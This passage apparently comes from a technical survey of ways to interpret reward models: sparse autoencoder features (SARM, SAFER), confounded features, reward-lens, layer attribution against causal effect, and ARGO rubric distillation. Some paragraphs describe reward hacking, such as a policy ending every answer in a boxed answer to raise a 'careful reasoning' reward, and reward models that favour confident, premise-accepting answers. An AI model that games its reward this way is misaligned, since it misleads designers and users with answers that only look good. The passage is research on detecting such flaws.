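The tree for the ten digits needed 15 branching points, and even at that size Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell how it worked. A tree for judging medical answers would probably have to be far larger, or branch on questions such as "is the dose correct?", which a network would have to answer.

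### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Large reward models don't have a tree to read, so some researchers analyse their activations, the lists of numbers that the network calculates as it processes a text. A single number in such a list often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the list into a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given text:

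z = TopK(W(x − b)).

Here x is the original list, W and b are learned, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder must also reconstruct x from z. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to stand for something more specific. Researchers then collect passages that activate a feature and have a language model label that feature.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made these features part of the reward itself. In their model, SARM, the reward is a weighted sum of the active features,

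r = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

so every point of the score belongs to some feature. GPT-4o wrote the labels. A feature labelled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, for example, and one labelled as calculations and programming has a positive weight.

The largest version of SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Skywork, an ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 71.8. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced SARM's autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features seem to help the model.

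Designers can also change one weight at a time. In one test, multiplying the weight of a safety-related feature raised the scores of safe answers to risky requests and left other scores almost unchanged. This edit is much more precise than retraining an ordinary reward model on new comparisons.

Interpreting a single score still takes a lot of work. The largest SARM has about 65,500 features, and up to 192 of them can be active for an answer. By comparison, Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics contain at most 20 criteria per prompt.

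Some of the labels are also doubtful. One feature is labelled "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another supposedly detects derogatory and offensive language, but it also activates on a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. A designer who trusted the second label might be surprised when SARM penalised jokes.

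Wang, Mu and colleagues retested SARM on general preference data. Judgements based on its feature descriptions had a correlation of only 0.09 with how strongly the features were active on new examples. The researchers were comparing SARM with their own method, and their data differed from the data in SARM's original tests, but the correlation is low enough to cast doubt on the descriptions.

### Using features to find bad training data

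Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder to audit the comparisons that a reward model learned from. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then looked for features that were much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. Each feature's score is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activity in chosen and rejected answers, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With h⁺ = 100, h⁻ = 300 and C = 100, the score is −0.4, which suggests that the feature tracks something unsafe.

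GPT-4o rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 of them. In a separate check of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating to over 80 per cent. The program then used the 32 features to score every comparison and removed those where the chosen answer looked least safe relative to the rejected one.

Retraining a one-billion-parameter reward model without the worst 4 per cent of comparisons, about 4,000, raised its accuracy on safety tests from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent. Removing the same number at random raised it to 93.0 per cent. For a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 94.9 to 96.5 per cent with targeted removal and fell to 94.3 per cent with random removal.

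The gains are modest, but designers can use this method without understanding the whole reward model. If a feature points to a suspicious comparison, a person can read the two answers and decide whether the label is wrong. Subgoal rewards have no equivalent comparisons to clean, so only learned reward models need this kind of checking.

### Features that track something else

A feature can separate good answers from bad ones and still not mean what its label suggests. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 highly rewarded and 1,000 poorly rewarded solutions to reasoning problems. A small set of features separated the two groups very clearly, and "good reasoning" would have been a natural label for them.

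The researchers then checked how well much simpler clues could do:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| the words in the solution | 0.84 |
| the words, without answer markers and similar cues | 0.83 |
| length, finished reasoning section and boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| length only | 0.60 |

AUC is the same measure as the AUROC reported for MiRA's milestones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of the good solutions, 99 per cent contained a boxed answer, compared with 69 per cent of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. That may overstate the case, since the result for the three structural cues varied a lot between tests, and the words alone did nearly as well. Differences in vocabulary or topic may also matter. Either way, the clear separation between good and bad solutions isn't evidence that the features detect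 sound reasoning.

This autoencoder was applied to a language model that writes solutions, but the same mistake could happen with a reward model. A feature labelled "careful reasoning" might reward any answer that ends in a box. A policy could then learn to end every answer in a box, right or wrong, and the designer would see the reward for careful reasoning go up.

Nadaf (2026) found a related problem with concepts using *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models. The library compares contrasting examples to find a direction in the network's activations for each concept, then measures how the reward changes when the activations move in that direction. In Skywork, the reward rose by 0.77 points for each unit moved in the "confidence" direction and by 0.71 for each unit in the "hedging" direction. These concepts are nearly opposites, so the two directions may share something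 that neither label describes.

Training could also change what a feature means, because it rewards the policy for triggering the feature, even in unintended ways. *Features as Rewards* (2026) provides some evidence that this need not happen. It trains a policy to make fewer unsupported claims, using a reward based on what a model's activations reveal about its beliefs. After training, this signal was as good at picking the best of several answers when computed from the trained model's activations as when computed from the original model's. During training, however, the reward always came from the original model's activations, so the policy could affect it only through the text it wrote.

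### Contributions and causes

A readout can add up exactly to a score and still give the wrong impression of what drove it. An ordinary reward model's final score is a sum, so Nadaf can divide it exactly among the network's parts. The two models he tested, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 64 main parts, two in each of 32 layers.

He then measured each part's effect by running the model on the preferred answer, replacing that part's activations with those from the other answer, and recording how much the reward changed. If the division of the score identified the causes of a high reward, parts with large contributions would tend to have large effects.

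Layers that contributed more to the score did not tend to have larger effects when their activations were replaced. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For one pair of answers, Skywork's last layer contributed the most to the score, but replacing its activations made almost no difference. Replacing those in the first layer had the largest effect. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the model can compensate for a late layer, while everything later depends on the early ones.

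The experiment used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations are very uncertain. The time required may be one reason for the small sample, since testing all 64 parts takes about 30 minutes per pair, while dividing up the score takes about 10 seconds. The first layer's large effect doesn't mean that it contains the model's preferences, because it processes the whole text before any other part does. A designer who wants to know why an answer scored well can't rely on either measure alone.

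### Writing a rubric for an existing reward model

The last approach leaves the network closed and describes its behaviour in words. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, developed a method at OpenAI called ARGO, which searches for a rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices:

1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
2. A judge, which is another language model, uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers.
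3. A program measures how closely the judge's preferences match those of the reward model.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics like the best ones, and the results also help to rewrite its instructions.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For the first, a judge using the best rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76 per cent of new pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a judge with no rubric would probably do better than guessing, so it's unclear how much of the agreement comes from the rubric.

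The rubrics revealed specific biases. According to one rubric, the reward model based on ordinary users rewarded concrete results such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also seemed to reward answers that accepted the user's premise and sounded confident, and to penalise those that refused to guess. The model based on experts seemed to reward direct answers and penalise invented details. A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of web pages, scored a page with a better layout higher even though some of its buttons were broken.

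A designer who read "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" could predict, without training a policy, that training might produce confident answers with more false claims. That prediction is more useful than a list of scores. But Sodhi and colleagues don't report training policies to check such predictions, and they say it is unclear whether training on a rubric with a bias edited out would produce a better policy.

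As the rubrics became more accurate, their scores became harder to calculate by hand. For the expert reward model, early rubrics contained many rules that capped the score, and later ones gave explicit weights, such as 30 per cent for fulfilling the task and 20 per cent for accuracy. The most accurate rubrics dropped most of these caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

The rubric and the reward model disagree on 24 per cent of pairs, and these disagreements could matter a great deal. Some biases, perhaps including a preference for answers that mention goblins, affect few comparisons. A rubric can omit such a bias and lose almost no accuracy, but training could still amplify it. The rubric also describes typical pairs of answers, while a heavily trained policy mostly writes answers near the top of the reward scale.

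### How the methods compare with subgoal rewards

The table compares these methods on the five premises:

| Method | Designers understand it | Names are grounded | Describes what training optimises | Helps to foresee results | Lasts as the reward grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named scores (ArmoRM) | probably | partly | yes | untested | partly |
| Sparse experts | partly | partly | only which expert counts | untested | unclear |
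| Decision trees | if small | if tests use measured quantities | yes, with hard rewards | in a few simple tasks | no |
| Autoencoder features (SARM) | partly | weakly | yes | little tested | unclear |
| Distilled rubric (ARGO) | probably | depends on the judge | for about 76% of pairs | plausible but untested | needs a new search after retraining |

Small decision trees come closest to meeting the first four premises, but only in tasks simple enough that a designer might have written the reward by hand. For language models, ArmoRM and SARM are better than ARGO at showing exactly how the final number was calculated. ARGO's descriptions are much easier to read, but they fit the reward less closely. The table omits SAFER and reward-lens because they help designers investigate a reward model but don't produce a readable version of the whole reward.

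Like ArmoRM, a rubric with a neural verifier uses a network to score each named quality and a formula to add up the scores. The objection to routing weights also applies to rubrics with graded scores, because a criterion's influence depends on how much its score varies as well as on its written weight. A verifier can also confuse completeness with quality. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier gave answers credit for reasons they did not contain.

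The main difference is that a rubric criterion can be more specific than an ArmoRM objective. ArmoRM's "correctness" covers every kind of question, and a designer can't easily tell whether a score of 0.8 is right. A person can check a rubric criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" by reading the answer. The designer can also reword that criterion, or replace the verifier with code that looks for the number. This advantage is smaller for criteria such as "well organised" or "helpful", where a verifier's yes is nearly as hard to check as ArmoRM's score.
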